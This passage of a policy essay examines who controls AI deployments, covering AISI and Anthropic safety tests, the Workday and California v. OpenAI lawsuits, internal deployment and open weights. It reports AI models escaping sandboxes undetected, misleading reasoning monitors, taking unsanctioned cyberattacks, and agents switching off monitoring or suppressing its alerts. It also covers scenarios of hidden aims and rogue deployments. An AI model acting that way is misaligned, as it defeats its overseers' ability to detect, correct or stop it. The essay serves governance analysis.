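AISI also told models to try to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are isolated environments meant to limit what a program can reach. The monitor had access only to the models' actions. In the sandbox with the weakest protection, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. However, Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes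 that needed the most complicated actions. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off.

A model's reasoning can also mislead a monitor that reads it. When Anthropic tried its new monitors on the earlier incidents, one that checked reasoning after the event missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's claims that everything was simulated. The company's live blocking monitors caught such behaviour reliably.

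### Has testing made any model safer?

AISI can't approve or ban a model. It passes its findings to developers so they can strengthen their safeguards before a wider release, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*. After several years of testing, there is less public evidence than one might expect that this has removed a particular danger.

The best numbers come from Anthropic's replica of the cybersecurity exercise, in which Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. More training aimed at good conduct also reduced the biased reasoning Anthropic had seen in the incidents. These are improvements, but 30% is still high, and Anthropic could not identify a single root cause.

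It is also unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to real use. In Anthropic's separate replay of the AISI incident, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%, according to Kumari. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models behaved better. The models may have been trained better or may have been better at noticing the test. Newer models also do not always behave better, since AISI found that GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks of this type in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

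Safeguards outside the model can help even when the model still behaves poorly. Anthropic found that the cyber filters on Claude Fable 5, its general-release model, would have blocked its three main incidents. A regulator should therefore want tests of the complete product, to see what would get through, and tests of the model with its safeguards off, which are more dangerous to run but show what it might do.

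### Rules for the tests themselves

Kanishka Narayan, the UK's minister for AI, told The Indian Express that the AISI incident showed how important testing is. He said AISI had discovered the behaviour and stopped it, and that the versions it tested weren't available to the public. This is a fair argument, because without the test, customers might have been the first to discover the problem.

The people whose systems the models attacked had not agreed to take part. The unsanctioned activity at AISI began on 25 July, and AISI's *Incident Report* says its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July. A law that requires dangerous tests without saying how to contain them could cause the harm it is meant to prevent. Legal duties that begin only when outsiders use a system may also come too late to cover the tests.

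AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after the incident. By October it had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs such tests, and it was resuming most of the evaluations, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Anthropic now sets requirements for outside partners that test its unreleased models without cyber safeguards. Legislators could require similar precautions of both developers and government testers. These would be a small burden compared with a long delay. Anthropic believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented its own incidents.

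Making the tests more reliable is harder. Countries use different methods, and Raconteur notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have objected to the lack of a common standard. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) proposes compulsory standard tests, somewhat like crash tests for cars, of how independently and persistently an agent pursues its goals. The tests would measure this from activity inside the model, which should be harder to fake than its answers. If this worked, it would weaken one of the assumptions behind Cohen and colleagues' dilemma, but nobody has yet shown that it works.

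A regulator could also use a limited release as a test. If the new system handled 1% of the 100 million daily uses for three days without a failure, those 3 million clean trials would lower the upper bound to about 100 failures a day at full scale. This works for mistakes that people notice and can correct, such as a wrong dose that a pharmacist catches, but only if someone can stop the system as soon as the first failures appear. It can't reveal an agent that is waiting for a better opportunity to misbehave, and it doesn't help with disasters that nobody can undo.

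## Which company controls a deployment?

Someone has to be able to stop a limited release when it goes wrong. In the hospital example, the hospital, the cloud company and the developer each have some control over the AI, so it helps to split control into separate powers.

### Six powers

Control of a deployment can be split among several companies. Anyone who can change a model's weights can change how that copy behaves. Whoever controls the model's release decides who gets it, but a developer that publishes the weights gives up this power permanently. The company that runs the computers can refuse to run the model, whatever the developer wants. Someone also sets the instructions and permissions, such as whether a hospital's AI can order a drug or only suggest a dose. Control also includes the power to monitor what the system does and to stop it.

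The table shows who usually holds each power in four arrangements. Contracts can reassign most of these powers, so anyone investigating a real case has to read the contracts.

| Power | Developer's own app | Developer's model sold through a cloud company | Open-weight model fine-tuned by a start-up and hosted elsewhere | Agent that hires other agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the weights | Developer | Developer, or the host if its licence allows | Start-up, for its own copy | The developer behind each agent |
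| Release the model | Developer | Developer, then the host | Original developer, once; start-up for its altered version | Each operator, for its own agent |
| Run or cut off the computers | Developer, or the cloud company it rents from | Host | Host | Several hosts, one or more per agent |
| Set instructions and permissions | Developer | Operator, within limits set by the developer and host | Start-up and its customers | First operator for the first agent; agents pass instructions on from there |
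| Monitor use | Developer | Operator and host; developer if the contract allows | Start-up, and the host to some extent | Each operator for its own part; often nobody for the whole |
| Stop it | Developer | Operator for its own service; host for all its customers | Start-up or host, for that copy | Each operator for its own agent only |

A developer that runs its own app comes closest to controlling the whole deployment, but it may depend on rented computers. OpenAI has computing deals with Amazon, Oracle, Google and CoreWeave as well as Microsoft, according to HotHardware's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*. If a start-up runs a copy of an open-weight model on a hosting company's computers, the model's original developer has no practical power over that copy. The hosting company can close the start-up's account, but the start-up can move its copy to another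 host.

Control is hardest to determine in a chain of agents run by different companies. The hospital might use an agent to arrange scans, and that agent might pass part of the job to a clinic's agent. The clinic's agent then books a courier through the courier company's agent to collect samples. The hospital's staff can stop their own agent at any time, but the courier may still come.

Permissions can also pass along the chain to people who weren't given them. For *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), Elsayed and Jones interviewed ten people who work on governing AI in large organisations. One, from healthcare, said that when an employee with access to patients' records creates an agent and shares it, the agent runs with the employee's access rights. A colleague who isn't allowed to see the records can then get them through the agent. Another interviewee asked, "Where's the kill switch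 in the chain?" Elsayed and Jones work for Credo AI, which sells software for managing AI risks and so benefits if companies worry about this, but the records example is easy to reproduce.

Few companies seem to monitor interactions between agents. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi (2026), in *Governing at Machine Speed*, cite an industry survey in which only 17% of organisations did so. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) explain in *Law at the Speed of AI* that the standards that let agents connect can show that an agent had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it.

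### Four questions about one harmful act

An investigator trying to find the party in control should start from a particular act and ask four questions about each party. Could it have prevented the act? What did it know, and what should it have known? How fast could it have acted? Could another party have overruled it?

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, give the questions about prevention and knowledge a mathematical form. They measure a party's causal contribution like this:

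**contribution = chance of the harm as things happened − chance of the harm without that party's decision.**

A party with a positive contribution is responsible only if it should have foreseen the harm. The standard is what a reasonably informed company in the same role would have expected, so a company can't escape responsibility by avoiding tests or keeping poor records. Responsibility is then proportional to contribution. Any share that doesn't fall on one of these parties goes to institutions, such as regulators or standards bodies, that could have closed the gap but didn't.

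Suppose the developer of the hospital's model produces a new version that occasionally misplaces a decimal point. The developer finds the fault in testing but tells nobody outside the company. On Monday the cloud company moves all its hospital customers to the new version. A week earlier, the hospital had dropped a pharmacist's check to save time. At 2 a.m. on Tuesday, a doctor looking after 40 patients approves a dose ten times too high, and the patient nearly dies. In the invented figures below, the chance of such an overdose that night is 5%.

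| Party | What it could have done | Chance of overdose if it had | Should it have foreseen the harm? | Time needed to step in | Who could overrule it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Fix the fault before release | 1% | Yes, its tests found the fault | Days | Nobody before release |
| Cloud company | Keep the old version | 1% | No, nobody warned it | An hour after an alert | Developer, by ending the licence |
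| Hospital | Keep the pharmacist's check | 1% | Yes, the check was there to catch wrong doses | Ten minutes after an alert | Cloud company, by cutting off the service |
| Doctor | Look up the dose | 3% | Yes, doctors know that doses can be wrong | Seconds | Hospital |

The three organisations each contributed 4 percentage points of risk and the doctor contributed 2. These add up to 14 points, well above the original 5% risk, because any one of several precautions would have removed most of it. The cloud company bears no responsibility because it couldn't have foreseen the harm. If institutions bear no share, the developer and the hospital are each 40% responsible and the doctor 20%.

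If the developer had warned the cloud company about the fault, the three organisations would have about 29% each and the doctor 14%. That gives the developer a good reason to disclose faults, but also a reason to send its customers a long list of every conceivable fault so that it can cite the list when something goes wrong.

The four questions have different answers. The three organisations rank equally on prevention. The developer ranks highest on knowledge because it had seen this exact fault, and the doctor ranks highest on speed, as the only person who could have stopped the first wrong dose. But the doctor couldn't bring back the pharmacist's check, and the cloud company, which could overrule the hospital, didn't know anything was wrong.

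The hospital probably controlled the deployment that night. It had chosen the settings the doctor worked under, could change them at any time, and could switch the feature off soon after the first alarm. The developer controlled the earlier decision to release a version it knew was faulty. If the same fault had shown up in 300 hospitals at once, only the cloud company could have restored the old version everywhere within an hour.

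Real investigators won't have figures like these. Hu and colleagues treat the contribution as a theoretical guide, which investigators could approximate by replaying a recorded run with one decision changed. Anthropic did something similar when it edited the evidence in Mythos 5's transcripts and reran the model, which isn't possible with a human decision-maker such as a tired doctor.

### Owners, boards and investors

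The hospital example treats each company as a single decision-maker, but a company's owner may be able to give it orders. A parent company can usually replace a subsidiary's managers, so it can influence how the subsidiary uses any of its powers. Courts still generally treat the two as separate, and ownership alone doesn't make the parent liable. In United States v. Bestfoods, a 1998 pollution case, the US Supreme Court held that a parent was directly liable as a factory's operator only if it had itself managed or directed operations related to the pollution. A comparable test for AI would depend on whether the parent's own staff had set the release date or switched off a safeguard.

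OpenAI's structure shows how much formal and practical control of a company can differ. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, is the parent of the for-profit business, OpenAI Group PBC. Microsoft owns about 27% of the business. It also supplies "a substantial portion of our financing and compute", OpenAI told investors in a document quoted in Mint's *OpenAI warns Microsoft could be a ‘risk factor’ in its business*. A stake of that size doesn't normally let a shareholder dictate a company's decisions, but a supplier can prevent the company from carrying out some of them by withholding computing.

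In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, and Altman was back within five days. The board had the legal power to remove him but couldn't keep him out. A board could be just as unable to stop a release that the staff and the main investor both wanted.

### The clause about AGI

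A contract can also determine what another company may deploy. For years, OpenAI could have cut Microsoft off from its technology by achieving AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the idea to 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. The clause made the definition of AGI worth a great deal of money. According to documents reported in 2024, the companies had agreed that AGI would be achieved when OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

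In October 2025 the companies weakened the clause. An independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI announced that Microsoft's rights to its models and products would run through 2032 and include models made after AGI. Verified AGI would still have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights and its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods.

The current terms between OpenAI and Microsoft date from 27 April 2026, and the summary published by OpenAI (2026) doesn't mention AGI. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". OpenAI may serve customers through any cloud company, although its products normally launch first on Microsoft's Azure. The Irish Times' *OpenAI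 and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) reported that the companies had scrapped the AGI clause, and quoted a person familiar with Microsoft's position as saying, "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty".

Before October 2025, if OpenAI had formally declared that AGI had arrived, its largest investor could have lost access to the technology. When Brockman said in September 2026 that he thought AGI had arrived, nothing in the published terms depended on it.

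The clause would have been an odd safety measure, because it settled who could profit from a very capable system but gave nobody a duty to test or stop one. The licence that replaced it matters more for control, because it leaves Microsoft with rights to OpenAI's models. If OpenAI withdrew a dangerous model from ChatGPT, it is unclear from the published summary whether Microsoft would have to withdraw it too.

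### Too many people to blame, or nobody

Dividing blame was difficult long before AI. In 1980 the political scientist Dennis Thompson described "the problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson rejected both blaming the person at the top and blaming everyone together. He argued that officials are responsible for what they help to cause unless they acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

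Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the idea to computers in 1996. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, some of them fatal. The causes included software errors, missing hardware safeguards and poor handling of early reports, so no single mistake explained the deaths. She also described other obstacles to accountability: people accept bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and software companies claim ownership of their products while refusing liability for them.

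AI agents add more parties to a deployment. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt argue in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that the EU's AI Act assumes the companies involved have clearly separate roles, while agents widen the gap between what those companies know. A company that builds a service on someone else's model may have a duty to oversee it but lack the information to do so.

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias raised the worry that there may be no one to blame for what a learning machine does, unlike the problem of many hands, where there are too many candidates. He argued that people can fairly be held responsible for a machine only if they can know and control what it will do. A learning machine changes its own behaviour through experience, so at some point its makers and operators can no longer predict it. He called the result a "responsibility gap".

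Critics think the gap is smaller than that, or doesn't exist. Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that we have several ways of holding people responsible, such as demanding an explanation or a repair, and that many of them still work when a machine surprises its makers. Others point out that releasing an unpredictable machine is itself a choice. The law is often consistent with this view. Blycha and colleagues note that the legal test is whether a company could foresee the *kind* of harm, not exactly how it would happen. The hospital only has to know that wrong doses happen, not which patient will get one.

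Matthias's argument still has merit for moral blame over a particular act. But companies now know that their models behave unpredictably, so unpredictability is a poor excuse for a company that chose to deploy one.

In work published in 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Elish studied who was blamed for accidents involving automated systems, including the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447. Blame often fell on the nearest human operator, who had limited control over what the system did. She called this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs a crash, because the human absorbs the blame and protects the technology and its makers. A handful of cases can't show how often this happens, but the Uber crash followed the same pattern. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment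 in 2023.

In the hospital example, the doctor whose name is on the prescription had the smallest share of responsibility among those who should have foreseen the harm.

### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells software that employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through it and got none of them. He applied for one at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected within an hour. In 2023 he sued Workday, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

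Workday says the employers are in control. A spokesperson told ITPro in *‘The claims in the suit are false’* that "our customers maintain full control of their hiring process". Workday also says its tools assess only job qualifications and that it tests them for bias.

In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the main claims go ahead. US discrimination law covers an employer's "agent" as well as the employer, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers had handed the job of rejecting candidates to Workday's software. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) describes a hypothetical that Lin put to Workday's lawyer, in which a software company screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college without telling the employers who use its software. The lawyer accepted that employers who didn't know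 about the screening wouldn't be liable for intentional discrimination, which means that nobody would be liable unless the software company was.

Lin called this "the very gap" that the law on agents exists to fill. The gap appears because the software company knows exactly what its tool does but another party has the legal duty, and a court can close it by extending the duty. It differs from Matthias's gap because nothing in the hypothetical is unpredictable.

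The plaintiffs will find it hard to show what Workday itself knew, because they can't see some of the most direct evidence. In June 2026 a judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protects the company's bias-testing data, Law360 reported.

The parties now dispute whether applicants can sue as a group. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed people over 40 to join a collective age claim. She rejected Workday's argument that the tools might affect applicants differently at different employers, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). Workday had told the court that employers using its software rejected 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. More than 15,000 people have joined the collective claim. In September 2026 a group of applicants also asked Lin to certify a class action, which could include millions of people, according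 to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026).

Workday opposed that request on 10 November 2026 and asked Lin to break up the age group as well. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says two companies built the three disputed features, each customer chooses whether to switch them on, and there is no evidence that the tools scored most of the 15,000. Workday is using the problem of many hands as a defence. It argues that if every employer set the software up differently, a court would have to work out job by job who was in control.

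Workday also offers a version of the prevention test. In the plaintiffs' accounts, applicants reported rejection or silence from both the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and the nearly 500 that hadn't. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because most applications anywhere end in rejection or silence. The useful comparison is how often similar applicants succeeded with the features on and off.

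Elish's pattern fits Workday's defence better than it fits the lawsuit. Workday puts the responsibility on recruiters and hiring managers, the people nearest to each rejection, while Mobley sued the company that makes the software. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminated against anyone.

### California v. OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. Dividing responsibility among several companies is much less of a problem here, because OpenAI had nearly all six powers. It trained the models, chose the tests, set the permissions and was supposed to be monitoring the agents. The dispute is mainly about what OpenAI should have foreseen.

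The state says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). The complaint says OpenAI reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing (International Business Times UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*). In June, a month before the attack, OpenAI's models allegedly obtained non-public data from Australian government websites. Bonta also cites OpenAI's own disclosure that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). If that is right, OpenAI was less able to monitor its agents than it appeared to be.

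OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had investigated the incident openly, published technical and independent reports, and strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI has also described the attack as evidence that agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed".

That description sounds like Matthias's responsibility gap, but it doesn't answer the state's argument, which is about decisions people made before the agents did anything. Someone at OpenAI chose the test, the environment and the amount of supervision. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta points out that OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. OpenAI could reply that an attack planned by a criminal is a different kind of harm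 from one begun by its own test agents. The June incident, if the state can prove it, makes that reply harder to defend. The point about other labs can also be used against OpenAI, since a careful company should expect a problem that everyone in the industry has.

The state has named OpenAI Group PBC and the nonprofit Foundation above it rather than blaming the engineer who misconfigured something, so this case doesn't fit Elish's pattern. It also listed 100 "Does", placeholders that let it add other parties later. Naming the Foundation raises the question of how far a parent is responsible for its subsidiary's tests.

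The state also had some influence. Bonta was one of the officials who cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, under a binding agreement that requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Knowing whether that committee could have stopped the July test, and whether anyone asked it to, would help show who was in control.

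No court has ruled on the claims. The state wants OpenAI to change its practices, give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and pay $2,500 per defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both named defendants, the penalty would be $400,000, a trivial sum for a company valued at $852 billion in April. A different way of counting violations could make the penalty much larger, but an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more.

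## What if a model is never released, or is released to everyone?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in OpenAI's own tests, so a duty that began at release wouldn't have covered them. A rule triggered by release also works badly once a developer has published a model's weights, because the developer can no longer carry out an order to stop the model.

### Models go to work before release

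A developer's staff usually use a new frontier model for weeks or months before the public gets it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a study from the safety organisation Apollo Research, reports that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, for at least six weeks before the company announced it.

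Much of the work is programming. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase as of May 2026, according to Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules*. OpenAI says it has built an "automated research intern" that completes well-defined tasks, while people still set research priorities and evaluate results (Business Report's *OpenAI’s AI agents are now outworking humans*). A model that is good at finding software flaws can also check the company's own systems.

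An AI developer's staff often use a different version of a model from the one customers get. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that developers often do research with "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request. An internal model may also be allowed to change the company's code or start a training run, which no customer's chatbot can do.

### Is most of the danger inside the company?

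Stix and colleagues worry most about models that help to build their successors. Suppose a model has a hidden aim that its developer's tests missed, and staff let it write the training code for the next model. It could pass the aim on to that model, which might be better at hiding it. If the first outside check comes when the developer wants to release the third or fourth model in the series, it comes far too late to fix the original problem.

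In their other scenario, which requires no hidden aim, a company that could run the equivalent of millions of AI researchers might gain enormous power without outsiders noticing. In the extreme case, whoever controlled the AI could use it to hack automated military systems and stage a coup.

Stix and colleagues also give reasons a company might keep its best model to itself. Using the model to automate its own research could be worth more than selling access, and rivals couldn't learn from the model by using it. One company, Safe Superintelligence, has said that its only product will be a safe superintelligence, so it may not release anything it builds before then.

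A rule that delays only release could leave the public further behind a developer's own staff, according to the 2026 essay *Beware delaying public deployment*. For example, a developer might finish a new model every four months and let its staff use each one immediately. If release comes two months later, the public is never more than one model behind. If it comes six months later, the public is one model behind half the time and two behind the other half, even though the developer's research hasn't slowed. The essay recommends against delaying release without also slowing development and internal use. It even favors having companies release models that can nearly automate AI research before using them for that research.

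That last idea is risky. The author concedes that delaying release probably reduces the danger from misuse in the short term, and that release lets rivals use a model to speed up their own research. Still, the basic point about the gap is right, and a legislature that wants more time for safety won't get much by delaying release while the laboratory keeps developing models.

How much of the danger comes from use inside the company depends on the type of harm. Release matters most for ordinary mistakes, such as wrong doses, because 100 million daily uses can cause more of them than a few thousand employees can. For loss of control, internal use may well matter more. METR studied four companies in early 2026 and concluded that their internal agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents running without human knowledge (*Progress Report*, 2026).

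### When does a developer count as a "deployer"?

Whether a law covers a developer's internal use of a model can depend on how the law defines deployment. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 American and European laws and bills. Some, such as the VET AI Act, a 2024 bill in the US Congress, define a deployer as an entity that operates an AI system "for internal use" or for a third party. Others define deploying a system as "using" it, as Colorado's 2024 AI Act did for high-risk systems. These definitions don't limit "use" to outsiders, so a developer whose staff use its own model could have a deployer's duties.

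This is a reasonable reading of the words, but it would achieve less than it seems to. Most of the texts were bills, and Colorado's law was about systems that help make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire, so it probably wouldn't cover a model that writes training code. Stix and colleagues say they aren't recommending this interpretation, only showing that the wording exists.

California's SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so the public report isn't due while a model stays inside the company. But the largest developers must send the state confidential summaries, normally every quarter, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must also review those assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company. Kwon and Casper note that the statute doesn't define "extensively". It could mean ten engineers using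 the model all day or a thousand using it once a week.

The EU's AI Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service "for own use". Kwon and Casper think this probably includes most models that developers use internally for real work, but *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats the question as open.

### OpenAI's reviews and its stop switch

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) requires a safety review before the company moves a model from research to use by employees, and another before it releases the model to customers.

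OpenAI's protections change once employees start using a model. During training, OpenAI doesn't yet trust the model's behaviour, so it relies heavily on isolation and monitoring, and it trains frontier models without live internet access. Employees can later give the model access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages and code, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. OpenAI then depends more on the model's good behaviour and on limits built into the surrounding system. It says it monitors all internal deployments that use tools.

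*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a central system at OpenAI that can also halt a research job. Each job gets an identification number. Whenever the job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room that the job may continue. If a monitor or a person orders a stop, Control Room marks the job as terminated and refuses its later requests. The stop can take up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores Control Room's earlier answers to cope with the number of requests. If Control Room fails, every request is refused.

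Putting the switch there is sensible, since researchers constantly rewrite the code for individual jobs and could easily break a safeguard inside it. But the 35 seconds start only when the order arrives, so if a monitor takes an hour to notice a problem, the model keeps running for an hour and 35 seconds after the problem starts. A halt also can't recall a message the model has already sent or stop a copy that someone is running elsewhere.

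The larger weakness is that OpenAI wrote the rules and decides whether a model has passed. Its safety group "may" review a decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board has oversight. In November, OpenAI agreed to let in outside assessors. Apollo Research will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable.

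Limited use by staff can be a valuable test of a model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods. Employees using it saw unwanted behaviour that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added a monitor that follows a whole session rather than single actions, and restored limited access. If a law had banned all staff use before approval, OpenAI might have found these problems later, when more people were using the model.

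### What a developer gives up by publishing the weights

A downloaded copy runs without contacting the developer, so the developer can't close a user's account or record what people ask. Filters that check requests and answers run on the host's computers, and a new host can leave them out. The model's trained refusal of dangerous requests comes with the weights, but cheap fine-tuning can remove it. If the developer finds a serious fault, it can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone switch to it.

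A leak has the same effect as releasing a model to everyone. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week anyone could download a copy.

Some control remains even when a model is released to everyone. The most valuable part is the decision to publish, because the developer can first test what other people could turn the model into. Before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI trained versions of them to perform as well as possible on biological and cyber tasks, and judged that even these fell short of its threshold for "High" capability. Testing only the unaltered models would have been much less informative, because people can alter a model once it is published.

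Hosting companies can refuse to run a dangerous model, and download sites can remove it, which would at least make it harder to find and use.

Controlling large-scale computing helps against someone who wants to run thousands of copies of a model or retrain it heavily, but it helps less against someone running a single copy. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights, which take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so nine chips can hold the model. At $2 an hour per chip, renting them costs $18 an hour. A compressed version needs fewer chips, and many smaller models run on a laptop.

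Governments can also regulate particular uses of a model. A health regulator could forbid hospitals from using any unapproved model to suggest doses, whoever made it. Most hospitals would obey because they are easy to find and could lose their licences, but a criminal gang wouldn't.

### The case for publishing anyway

Releasing a model's weights allows more scrutiny. Outside researchers can examine the activity inside the model and repeat an experiment on the same version years later, whereas a hosted model may change or disappear. A developer could instead give trusted researchers private access to the weights, but it would then choose who studies them.

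Publishing a model's weights also encourages competition. Several cloud companies can offer the same model and undercut each other, and a start-up can adapt it without paying to train its own. If only three companies could offer a model good enough for hospitals, they would have much more power over prices and terms.

Independence is the benefit that is hardest to get any other way. A hospital that runs its own copy can keep patients' records on its own computers, and no supplier can withdraw the model. A foreign government can't easily cut it off either. That risk is plausible, since the United States used export controls in 2026 to delay the deployment of Anthropic's Claude Fable, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*.

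The independence that open release gives the hospital also means a loss of control, because if nobody can take the model away from the hospital, nobody can take it away from the gang. Supporters of openness, including Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan in a 2024 paper with many colleagues, reply that the test should be *marginal risk*, meaning how much danger a published model adds to what people can already do with existing tools. This is a good test for most models, because blocking one protects almost nobody if an equally capable model is already available to download. But it offers little reassurance about the first published model with a new and dangerous ability, which is the one regulators should worry about.

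### Where should the duties begin?

A law could attach preventive duties to the start of training, the first internal use or release.

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | Theft or escape during training; models that never leave the company | Abilities nobody predicted; models below the computation threshold | Paperwork or delay for runs that fail or prove harmless |
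| First internal use | Months of coding, research and security work before release | Incidents during training and testing | Slower research; disputes about when use began |
| Release | Mistakes and misuse among customers; the last chance to stop publication | Everything earlier, and models kept inside | Later benefits for the public; a wider gap between internal and public models |

Only a rule triggered by training would have applied in September 2026, when a model OpenAI was still training got limited access to the internet. OpenAI responded by pausing training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days, IT之家 reported. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

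At the start of training, however, there is no model to test, so a regulator can check the computers' security and the monitoring plan but not what the model will be able to do. Waiting for approval can also be expensive. The 160,000 chips that could reach the Californian threshold in a week would cost about $7.7 million a day at $2 an hour each, so leaving them idle for a month would waste about $230 million. A developer could avoid most of that by applying early and using the chips for something else while it waits.

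OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* suggests a later check. Developers would need structured safety documentation before they *continue* any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. By then there is a partly trained model to examine.

An **internal-use** trigger best addresses the concerns of Stix and colleagues, but it is the hardest to enforce. Kwon and Casper note that a model can gradually change from an experiment into an everyday tool, with no clear date when internal use began. If its developer assesses it in January and retrains it daily through February, the assessment may be badly out of date by March. The regulator also needs to know a model's abilities and uses to tell whether the law applies, but may have no power to request that information until the law applies.

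A statute could avoid some of this by naming events that leave a record, such as the first time a model gets permission to change the company's main code or start a training run. Delaney and colleagues would require a new risk report whenever a developer starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. Someone then has to check the reports. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the governance research group GovAI, recommends keeping independent assessors inside companies continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

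Chemical regulation offers a precedent for permission with limits. Stix and colleagues explain that in the United States, a company that wants to try out a new chemical on a small market before general sale must first show the Environmental Protection Agency that the chemical won't pose an unreasonable risk. The permission then restricts how much the company can make and how many people it can expose. An AI developer might similarly get permission for 50 employees to use a model for a month, with monitoring and no access to the code that trains its successor. The developer could then still use limited staff use as a test.

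Release is much easier to see than training or internal use, and it is still the right time to check a product meant for millions of people, but it can't be the only time. The most sensible combination is a security check before training, a risk report before a model gets powerful permissions inside the company, and a test of the finished product before customers use it. Publishing the weights should require a separate, stricter test, even if the developer has already sold the model as a hosted service for a year without trouble, because the developer can't switch the model off once other people have the weights.

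## When does a government control a company's deployment?

A developer that hosts its own model can switch it off, so a government with authority over the developer can order the shutdown. The US government did roughly this in June 2026 to a model that had been on the market for three days. It used two other kinds of power that year, one when it fought Anthropic over how the military could use Claude and another when it reportedly asked AI companies to pause a line of research.

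### Four powers of a government

The table applies four kinds of state power to the hospital example.

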